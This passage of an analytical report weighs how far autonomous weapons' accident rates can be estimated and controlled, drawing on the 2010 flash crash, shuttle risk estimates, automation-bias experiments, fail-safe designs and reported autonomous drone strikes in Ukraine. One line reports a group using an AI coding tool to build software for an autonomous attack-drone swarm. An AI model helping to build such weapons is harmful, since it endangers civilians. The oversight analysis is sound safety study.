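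A test of one weapon also leaves out the other machines it will meet. The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, shows how that can matter. CNNMoney (2010) reported that staff at two US regulators had traced the crash to an investor's program for selling E-Minis, contracts for betting on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program sold more when trading volume rose. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, and other buyers took the first contracts. Volume rose, so the selling program offered still more. According to Scharre, a sale that would normally have taken several hours took 20 minutes.

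The investor could have tested the program alone for years without seeing this, because the crash depended on how other firms' programs reacted. Competitors rarely share their trading programs, and enemies are even less likely to share the software in their weapons.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using automated trading to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that helped cause the crash. If so, the trader may have been exploiting the programs' predictable responses. Scharre thinks there were probably several causes, as in other normal accidents. Experts who can't agree on why an accident happened will struggle to estimate how often it might happen again.

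After the crash, regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast. They trip a handful of times on an average day, but they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Sudden falls still happen, but the market has a way to stop them. Scharre warns that nobody can impose such a halt when two armies' weapons start reacting to each other. The comparison applies only to wars in which both sides field many fast autonomous weapons, not to a single Harpy looking for radars.

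In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) extends Perrow's theory to artificial intelligence in general. He argues that even programs with a narrow task often operate in competitive settings as parts of opaque, tightly coupled networks, so their failures can spread quickly and are hard to detect in time. He considers large cascading errors inevitable but thinks that understanding their causes can make AI safer to use. As Hawley did when warning about the Patriot, Maas predicts the kind of accident to expect but doesn't give a rate.

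### NASA's estimates for the space shuttle

When organisations cannot measure an accident rate by testing, they often rely on judgment instead. The physicist Richard Feynman compared such judgments in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry into the 1986 break-up of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

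The flight record was too short to support the managers' estimate. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8, and the managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure. Feynman started from the history of rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. He thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100.

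Feynman also found that officials had treated warnings as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Weapons testers could make the same mistake if they counted a trial as clean after a drone locked on to a bus and broke off at the last moment.

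Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. A later NASA analysis put the risk on the first shuttle flight at about 1 in 12. That figure is a model estimate, but it draws on three decades of flights, including both shuttle disasters.

### How far the uncertainty can shrink

The shuttle's history also supports the other side of the argument, because it suggests how wrong a careful estimate is likely to be. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the known risks of several technologies with their total risks, which include dangers that people had missed or underrated.

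| Technology | Total early risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Space shuttle, before *Challenger* | About 5 times |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 times |
| American Atlas rocket | About 3 times |
| American Delta rocket | About the same |
| US Army equipment, including helicopters and missiles | Up to about 3 times |

A ministry could therefore multiply its engineers' best estimate by ten and ask whether it could tolerate the result. This would give it a rough idea of the unknown risk. The Delta is an encouraging example. Its designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the unreliable parts. By the time the Delta flew, most of the unexpected problems had already appeared. Weapon designers could similarly build on proven systems. However, these records come mostly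 from machines that no enemy was trying to fool, and even a factor of ten is small compared with the 10,000-fold rise in the radar example.

**Staged fielding** means using a few weapons in limited settings first and adding more as their record grows. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. The early failure rate of US Army systems was up to six times the mature rate, partly because the technology improved later. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the space shuttle's risk barely fell in the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk rose by about 80 per cent after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris hit the shuttle. Over its life, the programme cut the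 risk by almost a factor of ten, but 14 astronauts died in the two disasters. If an army learned about its weapons in this way, civilians might be harmed in the process.

**Simulation** allows many more trials. At one second per simulated encounter, a single computer could run 30,000 trials in about eight hours and 60 million in just under two years. Butler and Finelli accept that very fast testing can work for systems that make few decisions. They calculate that if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a month could meet their strict standard after 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. They add that the tester also has to check whether each answer was right, though that is easier in a simulation, where the programmers know what every object is. But a simulator contains only the conditions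 somebody put into it. If nobody had modelled the date line, a simulated F-22 could have crossed the Pacific many times without trouble.

**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist wrote that autonomous software has "too many possible states" for anyone to test each one. A proof can cover them all. For example, engineers might prove that a drone's software never releases a weapon outside a set area or after a set time. For those limits, a proof is better than any number of trials, as long as the drone's clock and position data are correct. An enemy may be able to fake the position data. It is much harder to write an exact specification for recognising an enemy soldier. How much a proof lowers the overall accident rate depends on how many accidents the proven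 part of the software would otherwise have caused, which the proof doesn't show.

**Simple surroundings** probably help most in estimating the accident rate, because they make trials more like real use. Scharre gives the undersea environment, which has no civilians, as an example. A navy that uses an autonomous torpedo only in waters closed to civilian traffic can test for most of what the torpedo will meet there, though an enemy submarine may still have a new decoy. An army that sends a drone to look for fighters in a city could run just as many trials, but its estimate might be out of date as soon as the enemy changed tactics.

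## Does a human who can intervene limit the damage?

If nobody can precisely determine a weapon's accident rate in advance, it helps to have someone who can stop the weapon when it goes wrong. Scharre argues that we need not accept rare accidents, some perhaps catastrophic, in exchange for automation's speed and precision, because a person can still decide whether an automated weapon attacks. How much that person can limit the damage depends mostly on what they can see and how long they have to act.

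### Three jobs in one cockpit

Scharre separates three jobs that people now do when a semi-autonomous weapon attacks:

- As *essential operator*, a person does something the weapon needs in order to hit anything, such as steering it.
- As *moral agent*, a person judges whether the attack is justified, for instance whether a target is worth the likely harm to people nearby.
- As *fail-safe*, a person watches the weapon and stops it if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

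*Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015) describes an attack by two American F-15Es on a mobile radar in Serbia during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. One crew launched an AGM-130, a weapon with an infrared camera in its nose that an officer in the aircraft steers by remote control. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw a tower, then recognised the building as a church. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Other aircrew who studied the tape could not positively identify a radar on it.

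The officer was doing all three jobs. A satellite-guided bomb would take over the first, but the crew could keep the other two if they could still see the target and call the bomb off. Scharre expects machines to become better than people at the first job but thinks the other two will be far harder to automate.

Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel who flew in that campaign, tells the story to argue for keeping people in fighters. But the weapon had worked properly, and the crew caught a mistake made by people at headquarters, who had supplied the wrong coordinates. A Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, would probably have ignored the church too. The crew's experience did help others. Two weeks later Pietrucha led four aircraft whose crews found another church in their sights and also ditched their weapons. The crews of four more aircraft on the same mission found a private car and a busload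 of nuns, and took their weapons home.

A camera and a person at the controls are not always enough to limit the damage. Five days before the first church incident, another F-15E crew using the same type of weapon hit a passenger train on a bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia. NATO's commander said the train had come into view less than a second before impact.

### Approval as a circuit breaker

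In Perrow's terms, having a person approve each attack loosens the system's coupling by adding slack between one attack and the next. Scharre compares this to the stock market's circuit breakers. Approval is the stronger safeguard in one respect, because a semi-autonomous weapon can't fire until someone approves, whereas trading continues until something trips the breaker. But a person is less reliable than a breaker, since a tired operator may fail to stop a mistaken attack.

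Approval also provides slack only if the operator learns of a mistake before approving the next attack. Suppose a drone with eight missiles develops a fault that makes every target it proposes wrong, and its operator approves each one until a strike reveals the fault. If each strike has probability d of revealing the fault before the next approval, the expected number of wrong strikes is (1 − (1 − d)⁸) / d.

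| Chance that a wrong strike reveals the fault in time | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 5.7 |
| 0% | 8 |

An operator who clearly sees the result of each strike limits the damage to one or two strikes, even if they noticed nothing wrong beforehand. If the operator gets no feedback, having one barely reduces the damage.

Scharre's model of good practice is C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button, but doesn't aim the gun. One operator called this role "a final fail-safe". The United States designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which Scharre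 thinks explains why it has both safeguards.

Software can track aircraft more precisely than a person can, but a person can react to situations the programmers didn't anticipate. The two safeguards are only partly independent, though. If the operator sees only the radar track, a false track will fool both the operator and the software, much as the people aboard the *Gettysburg* shared their ship's wrong picture of the aircraft around it. A camera or a line to the control tower would give the operator something to check the track against.

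The supervisor's location also matters. The supervised weapons that Scharre describes sit on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, so the controls run through cables and the crew can physically disable the weapon. A remote supervisor has to intervene through software. An enemy who hacked that software could lock the supervisor out and make the weapon attack its own side.

### What Petrov's judgment can prove

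The classic case of a human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would hardly begin with so few missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had picked up nothing. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

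Petrov's case proves that a person can reject a machine's report for reasons that nobody wrote into the machine, even under extreme pressure. It doesn't show how often people will do so, because Petrov is famous for an alarm that turned out to be false, and a different officer on the same shift might have passed it on as real. Petrov also had no power to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, other people might still have caught the mistake.

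His success is also weaker evidence than it looks because real nuclear attacks are so rare. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been right throughout the Cold War. A designer could also have written his reasons down as rules, such as requiring radar to confirm satellite warnings. But a designer can't write down every such reason in advance, so a person still has an advantage in situations the rules don't cover.

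People can also contradict a computer that is right, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

### The chess partner who stopped helping

To show that people and machines work better together, Scharre wrote in 2016 that "centaur" chess teams, each made up of a human and a program, played better than either people or programs alone. Garry Kasparov started centaur chess in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue.

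Chess is no longer a good example, because programs have become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves, even in slow games. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws. Scharre noted that people already added nothing, and perhaps did harm, when they had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He expected that limit to rise until they added nothing however long they had.

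The decline of centaur chess points to a problem with the human fail-safe, although the comparison with war is loose because a chess program sees the whole board and the rules never change. As a program improves, a growing share of human vetoes will be mistakes. Suppose a targeting program is wrong once in 1,000 targets, and its operator stops 90 per cent of the wrong attacks but also 1 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 targets, the operator will stop about ten right attacks and, nine times in ten, the one wrong attack, so only about one veto in 12 will be correct.

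That may still be worth accepting. A drone crew that wrongly holds fire usually loses one chance to hit a target, while a correct veto may save a family. On a ship under missile attack, a mistaken veto could sink the ship, so the possible harm is closer to the possible benefit. The case for a human veto is therefore much stronger in attack than in missile defence, regardless of the results in chess.

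### Watching is a different job

UNIDIR objects that people misunderstand what automation does to the humans who remain. It calls the mistake the substitution myth, the belief that a machine simply takes over part of the work and leaves the rest as it was. In practice the work changes. Somebody who used to do the task now has to follow what the machine is doing, guess what it will do next and step in at short notice, and this can be more demanding than the original job. UNIDIR describes three conditions that together tend to produce "automation surprises":

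- the machine acts without a fresh instruction from its user
- the user has an incomplete idea of how it works
- the machine gives poor feedback about what it is doing and is about to do.

An autonomous weapon operating far from its user could easily meet all of them. UNIDIR concludes that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm, which leaves open the possibility that they help.

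The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a handover from automation to humans can go. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds they knew that they had lost their airspeed readings. They were trained professionals with several minutes to recover and their own lives at stake, but they kept misreading what the aircraft was doing, stalled it and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre, who recounts the accident, partly blames confusing displays and automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

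A weapon's supervisor may have much less time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on fighter pilots who would control drones flying beside them, suggests that a pilot choosing from a fast-changing list of targets could fail to notice that the software had wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, warns that time pressure may make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

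*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which software pointed out possible undersea threats. The software didn't improve people's performance when they were alert. When they were tired, it seemed to keep their detection rate from falling, but they also became more confident in their false alarms.

### Testing people who check machines

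Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Several recent experiments have measured it in tasks that resemble targeting, and their results differ widely.

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, though the participants didn't know this. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had been as willing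 to abandon right answers as wrong ones, so they kept some judgment of their own. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to copy real military procedures.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found much less deference among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 the cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who took the same test in 2022. On the easier pictures, wrong AI advice misled the cadets 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

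The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, as sensible users should. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, but can't show that it does. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice a danger when the machine gives no advice.

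The percentages in these two experiments are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large, and the tasks may explain it. The cadets could check the advice against the aircraft's features and a guide, while the people with the robot could check its assessment only against a fleeting memory. A person seems to be a much better fail-safe when they have evidence of their own.

Timing may matter for the same reason. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wearing virtual-reality headsets viewed the ground from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to classify each object as a target or non-target.

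| | AI gives its opinion at once | AI gives its opinion after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 87% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50% | 61% |
| Accuracy of simulated eight-person teams when the AI was wrong | 74% | 100% |

The delay gave people a chance to form their own view first. The slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But people followed its mistakes less often, even though its accuracy gave them more reason to trust it. The team results come from combining individual answers on a computer, and 17 is a small group. Still, they illustrate why adding supervisors may not help much, because if everyone follows the same wrong cue, the majority vote will be wrong too.

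The evidence for explanations, a popular remedy, is discouraging. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's answers did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

Machines can also influence the person making the moral decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. They then chose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical scenario. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians, the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human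 advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, requiring a human to make the moral decision doesn't guarantee that the judgment will be entirely the human's own.

### A wrong call in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment by starting from a decision he got wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

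Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close ground combat, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context and behaviour. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he does not believe more data or computing power will change this.

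His story is weak evidence that people choose targets more accurately than machines. He had experienced troops, air support and several sources of information, and he got it wrong because they all supported the same wrong conclusion. His claim about what AI can never do is also a forecast, and many such forecasts have proved wrong. The story is better evidence that a person who gives the order can take responsibility for it at once, and can learn from a panicked radio call that something has gone wrong. It also suggests reversing C-RAM's division of labour, so that the machine checks the human's judgment for flaws.

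### When the link is cut

A person can't intervene if they can't communicate with the weapon. Radio works poorly under water, and enemies jam it, as both sides do in Ukraine. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what an uncrewed vehicle will do when it loses contact, and Scharre describes three options.

| Design | Attacks targets that a person has already approved | Uses lethal force to defend itself | Attacks new targets that it finds |
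|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fail-safe drone can still do harm. If a family has moved into a building it was approved to strike since the link went down, nobody can tell the drone. A fail-dangerous drone might mistake a friendly radar for a threat and shoot at it, as an American F-16 pilot did in 2003. A fail-deadly drone becomes fully autonomous just when its operators lose contact with it. The hypothetical radar-hunting drone that kept following its orders for ten minutes after the enemy jammed its link was fail-deadly.

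The choice also affects what the enemy gains by jamming. Jamming a fail-safe drone stops it from attacking anything its operators had not already approved, which gives the enemy a strong reason to jam it and commanders a reason to prefer something deadlier. A fail-deadly drone keeps hunting for targets when jammed, but without a human supervisor. Scharre doubts that fail-deadly drones are needed, though he thinks limited self-defence may be worth allowing. He rejects cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and the operators would have given up their means of retaking control.

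After the link is lost, the only limits left are those people set before launch, above all on the weapon's search area, operating time, targets and ammunition. These limits reduce different parts of the risk. If encounters with things the weapon should spare rise in proportion to area and time, a drone that searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes will have one-eightieth as many as a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours. Carrying two missiles instead of eight does little to prevent the first mistake, but it cuts the worst case by three-quarters. Physical limits are also harder to defeat than programmed ones. An enemy can shift the boundary of a drone's search area by faking its position data, but can't add missiles or fuel.

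Restricting a weapon to a chosen area doesn't protect the people inside it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on such areas: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That may be tolerable in a trench line that civilians left long ago, but only if someone has checked that they are gone.

Restricting the type of target gives some protection inside the boundary. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons in use when he wrote attacked objects and vehicles, not people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post by the International Committee of the Red Cross, urges states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A weapon that targets only tanks should ignore a farmer on foot, though it could still mistake the farmer's tractor for a tank.

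## How have autonomous drones failed in the war in Ukraine?

Russia and Ukraine have both launched attack drones that nobody could watch or recall. There is little public evidence of how these drones fail, and most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It mainly concerns one Russian attack that killed three civilians and one Ukrainian test that killed soldiers.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

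On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One flew into the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), a same-day news report, also reported nine wounded.

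Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that software, not a person, had picked the drone's final target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a small plywood aircraft that normally has a pilot and a radio link. The Ukrainians reported four main findings:

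- The drones carried cameras but had no antenna for a link to an operator.
- About six flew together, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Each recovered drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's contents were not encrypted. They included pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code listing the kinds of object the drone was supposed to recognise and attack.

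Ukrainian officials believe that operators sent the drone to this station, that its software then aimed at the propane tanks, and that the drone failed to get round the building. These are inferences, and none of the accounts mentions a flight log or camera recording, so the drone may have crashed before its software had selected a target.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed people. Meduza notes that its wreckage doesn't appear in the New York Times article, whose reporters photographed the computers in two other, largely intact drones. The Insider, another Russian outlet, also says the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from this attack, and *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) says investigators found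 no antenna in the wreckage.

Autonomy is still the most likely explanation. Radio silence is weak evidence by itself, because drones that are steered through a fibre-optic cable or flown to fixed coordinates are silent too. The target-recognition code is stronger evidence. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

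"Fully autonomous" may overstate what the software did, though. If people chose the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone was more like the HARM missile, whose crew picks a particular radar, than the Harpy, which finds its own. It also matters whether the drone looks for something else on its list when it finds no tanks, but nobody has reported what it does then.

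### An accident or a plain miss?

The crash was a failure because the drone did not do what its operators intended. Whether it was also an accident depends on whom they meant to harm.

| What the operators intended | Accident? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the tanks and hurt nobody | Yes | Yes |
| To destroy the tanks, whoever was nearby | Yes, if "meant to harm" excludes deaths they merely put up with | Yes for the flats; for the people, it depends on how much collateral damage they were permitted to cause |
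| To kill people at the station | Only because the harm happened in the wrong place | Yes for the flats, doubtful for the people |

The petrol station looks like a deliberate target. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported Russian strikes on petrol stations in the Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions five days earlier. Anyone who attacks propane tanks at a city petrol station can expect people to be nearby. A direct hit on the tanks might have killed more of them, even though the drone would have worked as its operators intended.

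Little suggests that this was a system accident. The drone reportedly just missed its target because it could not fly round a building, and a block of flats near a city petrol station is a foreseeable obstacle. No one has reported that several faults combined, though they may have. For example, old terrain pictures could have led the drone in on a bad line, and the software could then have locked on too late for it to turn.

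It also isn't evidence of a targeting error, since the software apparently aimed at the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack. A pilot might have hit the same wall. But autonomy removed the chance that someone would see the wall or the people in time and turn away, as the F-15E crew did over the Serbian church.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In the Ukrainian test, held in 2024 near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters flew to the front and attacked whatever they identified in a chosen area. They had no video feed or other connection. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called this "Terminator Mode". He described the test to New Scientist, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats the main points. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck",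 according to the report.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers were killed, but adds "if true". Kokhanovskyy is not a neutral witness, because he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the trial. None of these accounts gives the exact date or explains what anyone checked beforehand about who was in the area.

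According to Kokhanovskyy, nothing failed and there was no accident. But the instructions were so broad that a failure would have been hard to recognise. A drone trained to attack only tanks has clearly failed if it hits a tractor. But if a drone is supposed to attack everything it finds in an area, its software can hardly choose a wrong target there. If it killed a farmer where the operators had assumed there were only soldiers, the death would still be an accident, but the mistake would be the operators' assumption.

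The result also doesn't account for most of the drones, and Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't explain what happened to them. If each of the ten could attack once, some must have missed, hit the same target as another drone, or found nothing. One academic whom New Scientist interviewed concluded that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping a human in the loop. That is a guess, but a plausible one, since the company never repeated the trial.

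### How jamming removes the operator

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. If a jammer blocks the signal, the pilot loses control, often before the drone reaches its target. From 2023, both sides worked on machine vision to address this. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software stores its image, and the drone homes in on it even if the link then fails.

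This keeps the choice of target with a person, but only if the link to the pilot lasts until the target comes into view. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by the American Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russia placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so Ukrainian drones struggled to stay connected after launch. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets from 500 metres. A drone that loses its pilot a few kilometres out therefore has nothing to lock on to, unless its software can find a target by itself.

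A drone built to work without a link from the start also gives off no control signal for the enemy to detect. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, said that Ukraine's jammers "can't do anything" against the new Molniyas. Ukraine has had to shoot them down instead. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that the first confirmed interception was in July.

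Full autonomy isn't the only way to counter jamming. Russia and Ukraine also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which enemies can't jam and which keeps a pilot in control to the end. The Institute for the Study of War thinks they did so because machine vision was not ready. By July 2026 Russia was also testing a fibre-optic version of its Molniya drone. An army that says jamming left it no choice but full autonomy should have to explain why a cable wouldn't work, perhaps because of the distance or the terrain.

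### What a cheap drone is worth fixing

The Molniya is among Russia's cheapest weapons, and Beskrestnov says Ukraine shoots down 30,000 of them a month. Most still have pilots, but he expects the software to spread. If 30,000 autonomous Molniyas reached their search areas and 1 in 1,000 attacked something its operators would have spared, there would be 30 wrong attacks.

A low price also weakens the financial reason to prevent failures. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time, so that each success costs $2,000. Raising the success rate to three in four would be worth at most $500 per drone. For a $1 million missile with the same success rate, the same improvement would be worth up to $500,000. The maker of an expendable drone may therefore prefer building more drones to improving them. This calculation counts only the owner's financial loss, which is the same whether a failed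 drone lands in a field or kills three people.

Cheap drones also have safety advantages. Their small warheads limit the harm from any one failure, and an army could afford thousands of test flights with unarmed drones. Russia seems to do much of its testing in combat instead. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes civilian engineers who experiment quickly outside the official arms industry, and a state that expands production only after a design has worked in battle. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, which would mean that the city's residents have been exposed to the tests.

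People can build autonomous drones without a large organisation or a safety department. Nvidia says it doesn't sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia and can't track every resold unit. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones.

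### The mistakes on record

In the clearest published case of a drone losing the right target, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone in automatic lock-on mode locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War describes the footage, which is from January 2024. This was a failure but, as far as anyone knows, not an accident. The drone also may not have been acting autonomously in the sense used here, because a human normally chooses the target before lock-on.

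In May 2025 a Ukrainian developer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets. In the July 2026 attack some of the Russian drones failed to explode. According to Beskrestnov, the Molniya that Ukraine intercepted had a separate circuit that sets off the explosive when someone opens the top cover. The circuit is meant to keep investigators out, but a dud with such a circuit could also kill a passer-by who opens it.

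An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, may have harmed civilians before July 2026. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an incident database, says the drone attacked groups of people, including at markets. An AI program wrote that summary, which gives no casualty count, so the entry is little more than a reason to investigate further.

None of these accounts describes an autonomous drone attacking its own side, but designers have considered the danger. One Russian model flies in groups and has coloured wings so that the drones can recognise each other.

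### Why nobody can work out an error rate

Calculating how often autonomous drones attack the wrong thing requires knowing how many have flown. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that selected its own targets. Nobody has shown that this rate continued until the Zaporizhzhia attack, but if it did, Russia would have launched between about 12,000 and 21,000 of them by then. Even a small fraction of that number would make it doubtful that the first documented civilian deaths were the first to occur.

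Somebody would also need to know what each drone was supposed to hit and what it did hit, but neither side has all of that information. The side that launches a drone knows the target but, without a link, may never see the result. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that nobody can verify what such a drone saw, even after the strike. Whoever collects the wreckage knows what was hit but has to guess the intended target. Both sides also have reasons to publish selectively, since Ukraine wants to publicise Russian attacks on civilians and neither army gains much by revealing its own failures. Ukraine's former defence minister said that its forces were testing similar systems in Crimea, and no deaths from those tests have become public. The tests may have gone well, or anyone who knows otherwise may have stayed silent.

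JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026) reports that UN monitors estimated the war killed 437 civilians in July 2026. Drones caused more than a quarter of the deaths, but the published breakdown does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, so the figures don't help much in assessing autonomous drones. The three people in Zaporizhzhia were less than 1 per cent of that month's dead, mostly because both sides use other weapons much more often.

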